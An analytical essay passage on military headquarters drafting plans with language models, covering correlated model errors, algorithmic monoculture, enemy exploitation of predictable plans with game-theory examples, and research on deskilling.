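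The formula applies when everyone is judging the same thing. Ten brigades planning ten different attacks are answering different questions, so the figure of 1.4 doesn't measure how often their plans would fail together. It is relevant to the judgements those plans share, such as where the enemy's reserve is and what it will do. A corps commander who hears the same answer from ten headquarters should first ask how many of them got it from the model.

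### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

The Pentagon offers its staff models from more than one company, so ten headquarters need not use the same one. Studies of older models suggest that using different models would reduce shared mistakes less than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%, though that baseline is a little low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would cluster on them too. More worryingly, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.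 The models tested include Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which date from 2024, so the study can't show whether the trend has continued.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. At 0.77, the formula makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. These models were also well out of date by the end of 2026.

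Some of that 0.77 comes from how Spiro measured error, not from mistakes the models share. Error was the model's stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). If two forecasters both give a coin toss 50%, their errors are identical every time, although neither has made a mistake. Also, the figure for people comes from earlier research on different questions. The models' errors are probably more alike than people's, but the gap may be smaller than it appears.

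### Are staffs any more independent?

Officers in different headquarters learn the same doctrine at the same colleges, and during an operation they read the same intelligence. Suppose that in 3% of campaigns something in that common background makes all ten staffs' plans fail, and that otherwise the plans fail independently, with each failing 52% of the time overall. All ten would then fail together 3.1% of the time, slightly more often than with the shared model. So even this small amount of shared error removes the staffs' advantage in the DASH 3 example. If the staffs' plans worked 60% of the time and the model's 70%, the same 3% would matter much less, because the model's plans would still all fail together 30% of the time.

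Spiro's other results support the view that people and models share biases. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Metaculus forecasters tended to overestimate the same kinds of events that the models later did. Both overestimated the chance of a yes by about 25 percentage points on technology questions and about 7 points on geopolitical ones. The correlation between the forecasters' biases and the models' was 0.87 across five subject areas, though that is a very small sample and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Spiro concludes that the models learned these biases from what people had written. If so, a staff that drafts by hand avoids fewer of the model's biases than it might expect.

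Spiro also looked for bias spreading from models to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. People's forecasts did move towards what the models would have predicted, but no more than one would expect from both approaching the truth. This is weak reassurance, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow them, unlike a tired staff whose model plans better than it does.

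People still seem to differ from one another more than models do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, while ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so mistakes that most people made did not count, which biases the comparison in people's favor. Officers trained in one system are also probably more alike than a crowd recruited online.

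### When a better ranking leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing a better algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions, even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

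The theorem assumes, first, that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who comes first, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. It also assumes that the firm choosing second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate shared ranking that each firm does better to use, whatever the other does. Yet the two hires would be better in total if both firms used their own rankings.

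For example, suppose two brigades need separate river crossings, and one of the three available is mined, though nobody knows which. Each brigade's own ranking puts the mined crossing first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The model's ranking puts it first 5% of the time, second 45% and last 50%. One brigade, picked at random, chooses first.

If both brigades use the model's list, they take its top two crossings, and one of them gets the mined crossing 50% of the time. If each uses its own list, the first brigade picks the mined crossing 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the first brigade has taken a safe crossing, and the second picks the mined one 35% of the time (20% plus half of 30%). The total is 20% + 0.8 × 35%, or 48%. The model gives a better first choice, but the second brigade needs to reassess the remaining crossings. If only one brigade stopped using the model,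 its own risk would rise from 25% to about 27%, so neither has a reason to stop by itself.

This problem arises only when headquarters compete for the same crossings, ports or tankers. If one can take the best option without leaving less for the others, a more accurate list is better on average. The problem also disappears if the model's lead over the staffs is large enough, because a nearly perfect list would send both brigades to safe crossings.

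An army has a higher headquarters that can assign the crossings, but if it assigns both from the model's list, the risk is still 50%. Letting the first brigade choose from the model's list and the second from its own list lowers the risk to about 38%. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a similar case, in which a hiring committee can gain by meeting again to rank the remaining candidates afresh before its second hire.

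In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg (a different Kleinberg), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that, in a broader version of the hiring model, firms that each choose their advice selfishly still get at least half of the best possible total. That is a modest guarantee for an army. It also requires that every ranking be more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order, so it may fail if the language model has a systematic bias.

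### One model as planner, enemy and umpire

The same problem can arise inside a single headquarters. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) describes a system in which five software agents propose friendly plans, others attack each plan as the enemy would, and an adjudicator revises the best two before one is selected. If one language model runs all of these agents, a staff may think its plan has passed several independent checks when the effective number is closer to one.

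Suppose the model's draft has a serious hidden fault 10% of the time, such as assuming that a weak bridge can carry tanks. An umpire with different blind spots might miss one fault in five, so 2% of plans would go out with a fault. An umpire that shares the drafter's blind spots might miss four in five, so 8% would. The agent playing the enemy wouldn't help if it also assumed the bridge would hold. These rates are invented, but Kim and colleagues observed this kind of shared error when they used models to mark other models' answers. The judging model counted a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company.

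Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a wargame in which officers at the Army's staff college used an AI agent to judge the fighting and work out the enemy's reactions. When the officers described every friendly action in detail, the results consistently favoured their own side, and they often had to intervene. A second agent, told only the main effort and key tasks, gave more realistic results. A model's draft plan is also a detailed account of friendly actions, so a staff that pastes the whole draft into the judging agent's instructions may get the same bias.

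The agent was still useful. On one turn, it estimated that a battalion attacking a larger force would keep 75% of its combat power, which the officers thought too optimistic. The agent explained that it had counted the full effect of the available aircraft and artillery. The officers had assumed, without noticing, that this support would have little effect. When they reran the turn with weak support, the figure fell to 55%. A model can evidently correct a staff's assumptions, which is a good reason to have one umpire a plan that people wrote. A different model or an officer would be a better umpire for a plan that the model wrote.

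If only one model is available, giving copies of it different roles helps a little. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies roles such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. The ten copies were then equivalent to about 2 independent forecasters, up from about 1.6.

### Does it help to use several models?

Using different models instead of copies of one helps somewhat. When Begin and colleagues compared different small models, the correlation fell to about 0.40, which would make ten of them worth about 2.2 forecasters. Kohli's panel of larger models did no better, and its best member matched or beat the whole panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong when they agreed. A panel with a low effective number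 can still be useful, though. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 model judges labelling products for online shops were worth only about 2.6 votes, but together they beat every individual judge.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen 2026), the most recent large comparison, covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could be right more than 94.8% of the time. The paper also proves that two groups of three or more models can have identical pairwise correlations but very different rates of total failure, where every model fails at once. An army worried about losing ten plans at once therefore has to measure total failure directly.

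The form of the question also mattered. When Chen asked science questions with the possible answers listed, the models practically never all failed together, but without the list they all failed on 10 of 79 questions. A request for a course of action is much more like a question without listed answers, since nobody gives the model a list of plans to choose from.

Mixing models works best when they are about equally good. In Chen's tests on hard questions, a majority vote among three models of unequal quality was on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three alone. Three models of similar quality beat three attempts by the best single model by only about 2.7 points.

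Accuracy can matter more than variety. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept it with probability

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of models checking the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, that cuts shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 would cut them to 2.0%. In the paper's tests, which read the models' answers from their internal activity, the benefit of mixing families was small and inconsistent. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

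Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check that works even when nobody knows the right answer. A staff could ask two models separately whether a bridge can carry tanks and whether it is too weak for tanks. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. The check can't catch models that are wrong but consistent, which are the ones most likely to convince a staff.

Agreement between models is persuasive, too. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five simple prediction programs. People were more accurate with three programs than with one, but no more accurate with five than with three. They relied on the programs too much when most of them agreed, and a single dissenting program reduced the pressure to conform. These programs were chosen to differ from one another, so agreement between language models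 may deserve even less trust.

Using several suppliers is more certain to help against sabotage than against shared mistakes. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, worried that troops might depend too much on a single untrustworthy tool, which a rogue developer could poison. A second company's model would probably not have that fault, but it would offer less protection against a misreading of the enemy that both models learned from the same books.

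A staff college could find out how much protection a second model gives by running every approved model on old exercise problems and counting how often they all fail on the same one. This need not be expensive. Chen's reported experiments cost about $270 in all, though expert graders for military plans would add a good deal. If the models often fail together, an army that needs only one or two of its ten plans to succeed would gain more from having a few headquarters draft by hand than from buying another model. The best choices would be headquarters whose officers are planning in their own specialities, because their drafts fall least short of the model's.

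## Can an enemy exploit plans that a model makes predictable?

Ten headquarters that share a model may fail together by accident. An enemy who can guess what the model will recommend can also make them fail together by preparing for those recommendations.

A relief convoy bound for a flooded town should take the fastest road, because the flood won't change in response to its route. If the convoy is carrying ammunition to a besieged town, the enemy can also see which road is fastest and will probably mine it. Always taking the slow road works only until the enemy notices. The convoy does best to pick its road at random, with odds that make mining either road equally useful to the enemy. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Viability scores like those from DASH 3 don't measure how predictable the choice of road is, since both roads may be passable.

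### The more tempting pass

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested language models on a small game of this kind, which Goeree and Holt (2001) had earlier tried on students in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*. One player, Row, can be pictured as a brigade that can attack through a northern pass (Top) or a southern one (Bottom). The other, Column, is an enemy with a single reserve, which can guard the south (Left) or the north (Right). Both choose at the same moment. The table lists Row's prize first and Column's second.

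| | Column guards south (Left) | Column guards north (Right) |
|---|---|---|
| Row attacks north (Top) | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row attacks south (Bottom) | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

An unguarded northern pass is worth 8 to Row, four times as much as an unguarded southern one, but if Row attacks in the north more than half the time, Column should always guard that pass. When Row attacks in the north (Top) with probability *p*, Column earns 2 − *p* from guarding the south (Left) and 1 + *p* from guarding the north (Right). Column has no reason to prefer either pass only when *p* is one half, where these payoffs are equal.

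Row is indifferent between the passes when Column plays Left with a probability *q* that satisfies

$$1 + 7q = 2 - q$$

which gives *q* = 1/8. These odds are the game's equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing alone, and Row earns 1.875 on average. Oddly, the size of the northern prize has no effect on how often Row should attack there. It only changes how often Column guards the north.

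If Row instead plays Top 96% of the time, it still earns 1.875 as long as Column keeps to its equilibrium odds. But if Column learns of the habit, it always plays Right, and Row earns 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 1.04, which is 45% less. Column's earnings rise from 1.5 to 1.96.

Predictability hurts the brigade only if the enemy is very sure where it will attack. A brigade that always attacks in the north scores more than 1.875 unless the enemy guards the north at least seven times in eight. A favourite plan can therefore remain the best choice even if the enemy often anticipates it.

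The game is easier for Row than war would be in one respect, because Column only wants its own prize. Against an enemy who only wanted to keep Row's winnings down, Row should change its odds and play Top only one time in eight, which guarantees an average of 1.875 whatever Column does.

### What the models chose

Foster gave the game to three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The instructions described a one-time choice against "another participant" and did not mention equilibrium or chance. Foster varied the prizes, the letters labeling the options and the order in which they appeared, and started a new conversation for every decision.

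When the northern prize was 8 and the models could reason before answering, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In many of these replies, the model had first worked out the right odds. Foster read a random sample of replies, and in all 16 from Gemma the model calculated the equilibrium correctly but then argued for a single option anyway, in one case writing "But since I have to pick one" before picking Top.

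Choosing Top is defensible in a single game against a stranger, because if Column were equally likely to guard either pass, Top would earn 4.5 on average and Bottom 1.5. It becomes a weakness when many copies of the model face the same problem. When playing as Row, two copies of one model given the same instructions made the same choice between 90% and 99% of the time, whereas two players following the equilibrium would agree only half the time. Foster points out that what an opponent learns from playing one copy could therefore help it against the others.

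Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number. In a separate task that told them exactly how often to choose each option, the tool cut their average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3, about what perfect execution would show in samples of that size. In the game, the models had to decide for themselves whether to use the tool and what odds to play. The table shows how often they then chose Top when the prize was 8. It also shows how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn by learning the model's habits, averaged over both roles and all the prizes.

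| Model | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 55% | 26% | −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 58% | 24% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 53% | 56% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99% | 24% | 11% |

For Haiku and Luna, the opponent's remaining gain could be due to chance. Gemma used the tool to draw a number in only 21 of its 1,440 decisions as Row in this version of the game. The tool fixed how the models carried out a mixed strategy but not how they chose the odds.

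### Why models repeat themselves

The training that makes a model useful may also make it predictable. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared raw Llama 3.1 models with "aligned" versions trained further to follow instructions and behave well. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned versions strongly favoured 7. In a game of hide and seek, a seeker who knew the model's probabilities would find a perfectly random hider about 14% of the time. The seeker found the large raw model 24.5% of the time and Meta's aligned version 69%.

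Other models have the same trouble following odds they are given. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise, and got "0" nearly every time. Showing a model its earlier answers doesn't help much. When Foster did this with even odds, five of the six models chose each option about half the time, but they did so by alternating, so an opponent could usually predict each choice from the one before.

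Telling a model to play randomly works better with stronger models. In Yang (2025), *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, models raced seven horses against each other, and the program offered each model a randomly chosen horse every round. The stronger models accepted this horse more often when the instructions said that random play was the equilibrium. The weaker models mostly stuck to their own patterns, which the stronger models exploited.

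### Do stronger models have the same weakness?

The commercial models Foster tested are smaller and cheaper, and choosing between two letters is very different from writing a course of action. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on harder games. They generated fifty card-betting games that no model was likely to have seen and held a tournament of twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

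The researchers put the same question to each model ten times at points where perfect play calls for a random choice. No model mixed its answers as it should have, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points. But an opponent who exploited its choices there would gain only about 0.02 chips a deal, and about 0.06 against the leading models on average. The leading models also broke even against perfect opponents in the 27 games that the researchers could solve.

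Knowing an opponent's whole strategy was worth far more. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed programs, with and without a full description of the program's strategy. Models gained 0.72 chips a game from the description, which equals the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the average model in the tournament. The programs had weaknesses, so an opponent would presumably gain less from knowing GPT-6 Astra's strategy. The result still suggests that an enemy gains most from knowing how a headquarters plans in general, and that a model's failure to mix may account for a small part of that gain.

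### What an enemy would need

To exploit a staff's reliance on a model, an enemy would need three things, none of which is certain: the same model or a similar one, a fair guess at what the staff had told the model, and model behaviour that stayed stable from one use to the next.

An enemy may not need the same model to predict a staff's plans. In the card games, models of similar ability agreed more often than other pairs did, but models from the same company did not. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models and found that different models often gave very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly compared it to a river.

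*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence doesn't show that models have become uniform. The measure that Jiang and colleagues used would count between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas as near-duplicates. Schaeffer and colleagues also found a long tail of unusual metaphors, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. But an enemy doesn't need to know the whole range of what a model might write. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test of fifteen newer models, 85% of the replies that committed to one metaphor still chose the river, so anyone guessing "river" would usually have been right.

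Studies of military decisions by models that are now long out of date suggest that using one model to predict another's plans can mislead an enemy. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about equally often, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels, so an enemy who used it to predict GPT-4o would have overestimated the chance of an attack. *The Prompt War* (2025) reports that models differed widely in how likely they were to support a military intervention, although much the same factors affected all their choices, chiefly public support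 and the chance of victory.

The inputs are harder for an enemy to guess than the model. A draft depends on the order from above, the intelligence summary and the state of each battalion, much of which the enemy can't see. Similarly, a card player who always bets with a king and folds with a ten follows a fixed rule, but an opponent who can't see the cards still finds the bets hard to predict. Hidden inputs offer less protection when the terrain makes one option stand out. When one option had a clearly higher payoff, Foster's reasoning models hardly changed their answers with the wording. An enemy might therefore expect an attack through the best pass without knowing exactly what the staff typed.

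The models' habits may also change, because companies replace their models every few months. Foster leaves open whether those habits persist in other settings and whether opponents would actually learn to exploit them. An enemy might also study a headquarters' past decisions instead of its software. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini played simulated nuclear crises against one another and forecast each other's moves from past behaviour. On an escalation scale where a strategic nuclear threat counted as 850, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average and Gemini's by 149. The models' forecasts were usually fairly accurate but sometimes badly wrong when the stakes were highest.

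*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that the outputs of language models are inherently unpredictable and therefore hard for commanders to control. Both concerns can be right. A model might choose the obvious pass nineteen times in twenty and something bizarre the other time. The enemy can then prepare to defend the obvious pass, and the commander still has to worry about the bizarre choice. An occasional strange plan gives little protection, because nobody chose it to surprise the enemy.

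### Staffs have habits too

People did no better than the models in the original game. In Goeree and Holt's version with the large prize, 24 of the 25 students who played Row chose Top. Those playing Column seem to have expected this, since 84% of them chose Right. That was just short of the seven in eight at which Top and Bottom would have earned the same. Top still earned about 85 cents on average, compared with 74 for Bottom, so the Row players lost no money by being predictable. Goeree and Holt also cite experiments with similar games in which people kept favouring the large prize after as many as 50 rounds.

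Practice seems to help. Foster notes that professional tennis players and penalty takers come closer to the ideal mix. But they play the same contest for years against opponents who exploit any habit, while a staff may fight a particular enemy only once.

Doctrine also gives staffs habits, which an enemy can learn from an army's manuals and past campaigns. Software may make this easier. In a commentary for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Patrick Cronin warns that defence planners in Beijing or Pyongyang may come to believe that AI tools can predict what the United States will do. Such tools could be used just as well against staffs that plan by hand as against those that use a model.

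What matters for drafting is therefore how much more predictable the model's plans are than the staff's. As before, let *a* be the chance that the model's draft is viable and *b* the chance that the staff's is. Let *g*<sub>M</sub> and *g*<sub>S</sub> be the chances that the enemy guesses each plan, and *d* the share of a plan's chances that a correct guess destroys. If viable plans from either source do equally well against an enemy who has guessed wrong, the model's draft is still the better one when

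$$a(1 - g_M d) > b(1 - g_S d)$$

Even if the enemy always guessed the model's plan and never the staff's, a correct guess would have to cut the plan's chances by just over half to make the staff's plan the better one, given the DASH 3 figures of 97% for the model and 48% for the staff. With figures of 70% and 60%, a cut of about 14% would be enough. Both calculations unrealistically assume that the enemy never guesses the staff's plan. If the enemy instead guesses the model's plan 60% of the time and the staff's 40%, and a correct guess halves a plan's chances, the 70% and 60% become 49% and 48%. Predictability is thus a serious objection when the two plans are about equally good, but a weak one when the model's is much better.

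### Choosing by dice

A commander can also use the model's good plans without being predictable, by choosing at random among several of them. Suppose the model's best plan wins 80% of the time against an enemy who isn't expecting it and 40% against one who is, while its second-best plan wins 70% and 30% in the same two cases. If the staff always uses the best plan and the enemy knows this, the plan wins 40% of the time. If the commander tosses a coin between the two, the chance of winning is 55% whichever plan the enemy prepares for. The commander should therefore use the second plan half the time, even though it is less likely to win than the best plan in both cases.

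Against an enemy who is equally likely to prepare for either plan, always using the best one would win 60% of the time, five points more than flipping a coin. The coin does better only if the enemy would otherwise expect the best plan more than 62.5% of the time. Small mistakes in the odds do little harm. Using the best plan 60% of the time instead of 50% would still win at least 52% of the time.

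A commander choosing between plans at random should include a second plan only if it does better as a surprise than the favourite does when the enemy expects it. If the favourite wins 40% of the time when expected and the second plan would win only 35% even as a surprise, the commander should always use the favourite.

The drafts also have to differ in ways that matter to the enemy, which ten versions of the same attack through the northern pass would not. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of models' answers. But some instructions may achieve little. In the wargame, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference even when they described every player as a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. A staff would probably do better to ask for specific differences, such as one plan that attacks in the north, another in the south and perhaps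 a third that waits a day.

An officer should then make the draw with dice or a random-number generator, because a model asked to pick at random may pick the plan it produces most often. The officers still have to set the odds, which means judging how each plan would do if the enemy expected it. They also have to check and wargame two or three drafts instead of one, and make the draw early enough for the battalions to prepare. This could be worth the trouble for a brigade's main attack against an enemy who has watched the brigade for months, but it may not be for an ordinary resupply run.

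### Does an independent draft add surprise?

A staff that always uses its own draft replaces the model's habit with its own. In the game of the two passes, students and models had the same habit, so using the students' plans instead of the models' would not have surprised an opponent.

Independent drafting makes more difference across an army than within one headquarters. Li and colleagues found that people's short stories varied more than a model's when both worked from the same prompt, and plans drafted by ten staffs may likewise vary more than a model's. An enemy who has fought one brigade would then learn less about the next than if both had used the same model. Nobody seems to have measured this advantage for military plans, and shared doctrine probably reduces it.

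Within one headquarters, an independent idea is most useful as one more option when the commander chooses a plan at random. Each officer need only write a few lines before reading the model's draft, and the model can turn the most promising ideas into complete plans. The officers can then check those plans and drop the weak ones before the commander chooses.

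## Do staffs that stop drafting lose the ability to judge a draft?

Officers who check a model's plans and reject the weak ones use judgement they gained partly by writing plans themselves. If the model does nearly all the drafting for ten years, the majors who then check its work may hardly ever have written a plan. Researchers call it deskilling when people lose an ability, or never develop it, because a machine does the task.

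A staff that stops drafting could lose three abilities. Drafting is writing a course of action from scratch. Checking is finding the flaws in a plan that someone else, or a model, wrote. Unaided planning is planning without a model, which a staff has to do when the network is down. The 101st Airborne brigade warned after Fort Polk that connectivity will fail.

A staff that can no longer draft plans can't plan without the model either, since that is drafting under worse conditions. Checking a plan depends less directly on being able to draft one. An officer who has never designed an attack can still work out by multiplication that a column has too little fuel. But an officer probably needs to have planned a crossing to notice that nobody has orders to guard the bridge afterwards.

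Military writers have begun to worry that staffs that stop drafting will lose the ability to judge a draft. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* in Foreign Affairs in August 2026. According to CSET, the essay examines how the Pentagon's growing use of more capable AI systems in operations and training could affect military decision-making and human judgement. Officers who also train with the model may have nowhere left to practise without it.

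David Guthrie, writing on an Australian Army website, argues that officers who let AI frame problems and generate options give up the "productive struggle" that forms judgement. He fears an army of "validators rather than thinkers", but offers no data on planners. A staff that starts from model drafts needs good validators, so his objection depends on whether people can validate a plan well without having framed problems and generated options themselves.

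### Working without the help

The largest experiments on losing AI help used much simpler tasks than planning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through twelve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, and could get each one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Those who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 73% and skipped 11%.

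Part of that 16-point gap may come from how the researchers screened participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a person who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by asking GPT-5. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with the assistant. In the next trial, the researchers screened people before anyone had help, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the last trial, on reading comprehension, people who had received help again skipped more questions, and they got 76% right, compared with 89% for the others.

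The loss was mostly among people who used the assistant mainly to get answers. In the better-screened fractions trial, they solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as those who had worked alone. People chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. They had, however, done about equally well on a short pretest.

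People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that they instead get used to seeing problems solved in seconds, so working alone feels harder than it did before. The participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they also had little reason to persist, unlike an officer whose network fails during a battle. The trials show that performance can drop as soon as help disappears, but they can't show whether an experienced officer's skill declines over years.

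A somewhat longer experiment found no loss on average among people who had received good help. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 graduates puzzles that involved ordering six objects from a set of clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes at the start and again at the end. In the twenty minutes between, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI for help. The AI was always right, and revealed the positions of three objects to one group and one object to the other. When participants worked alone again, the group that had been shown three positions did about as well as the group that never had help. The group shown one position did somewhat worse, though the evidence for this was only suggestive.

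That average hides a difference between stronger and weaker solvers. Stronger solvers who had had the better help later placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.82 for stronger solvers who had never had any help. Weaker solvers who had had the better help placed 2.63, compared with 3.36 for weaker solvers who had never had any. The weaker solvers had asked for help earlier and more often than the stronger ones, yet they were slightly more confident that they had found a strategy. If staffs behave the same way, an army that tracked only its average performance could miss a decline in its weakest headquarters, and the officers there might not notice it either.

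People who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later did worse than people of similar initial ability who had used none. They placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99, and took about 50% longer. Light users did no worse than their matched peers. But Wu and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use, and people who were going to learn less anyway may have asked for more help.

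### What happens to experts?

Experienced doctors are a closer match for experienced officers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied specialists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced software that flags adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, on the live image. The doctors had it on some days and not on others.

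In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without the software, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the true fall could be small or very large.

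This observational study compared different patients at different times. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but something else may have changed at the clinics in those months. The doctors also seem unlikely to have forgotten so quickly how to do something they had done 2,000 times. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of such tools can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without them. If so, the doctors' effort had declined more than their ability, and a warning might restore some of that effort.

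Other specialists are less worried. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study of similar software by Okumura and colleagues, treats that study's results as reassuring. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American that it would take more studies to confirm the effect.

The clearest example of experts forgetting their skills comes from accountancy. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, published a study of accountants who had relied for more than ten years on an automated system that didn't use AI. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered only one group, and bookkeeping is much more repetitive than planning a river crossing. But an army's drafting skills might also take about ten years to disappear, so the case is more relevant than a fifteen-minute experiment.

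### Checking without having drafted

In most of these studies, people got worse at the job the software had been doing for them. The doctors who had used software to spot growths, for example, afterwards spotted fewer without it. A staff that starts from model drafts stops drafting but still checks plans every day. If it is like the doctors, it should get worse at planning unaided and might even get better at checking. The worry that it will get worse at checking depends on the further claim that people learn to find faults partly by writing.

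*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the best evidence for that claim. In the study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster at the tasks.

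The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people working alone ran into more errors and had to fix them. So when a machine did the writing, people were worse at finding the kinds of mistakes it might make. But the breakdown by question type was exploratory, with only 26 people in each group.

These programmers were learning something new, so the result applies most directly to a captain in a first staff job. It may also apply to experienced officers, since more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years and they too learned less on average with the assistant. An experienced staff facing an unfamiliar enemy or a new kind of drone also has to learn something new. The result doesn't show that officers who already check plans well would lose that ability if they stopped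 drafting.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether it wrote the code. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it generate code and then asked it questions until they understood the result. They averaged 86% and took about four and a half minutes longer. Six people are too few to settle the question, but a staff could try the same approach by having the model draft a plan and then asking it, for example, why the reserve is where it is.

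Officers may also stop checking drafts while they still know how to. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. Practice in drafting wouldn't necessarily fix that.

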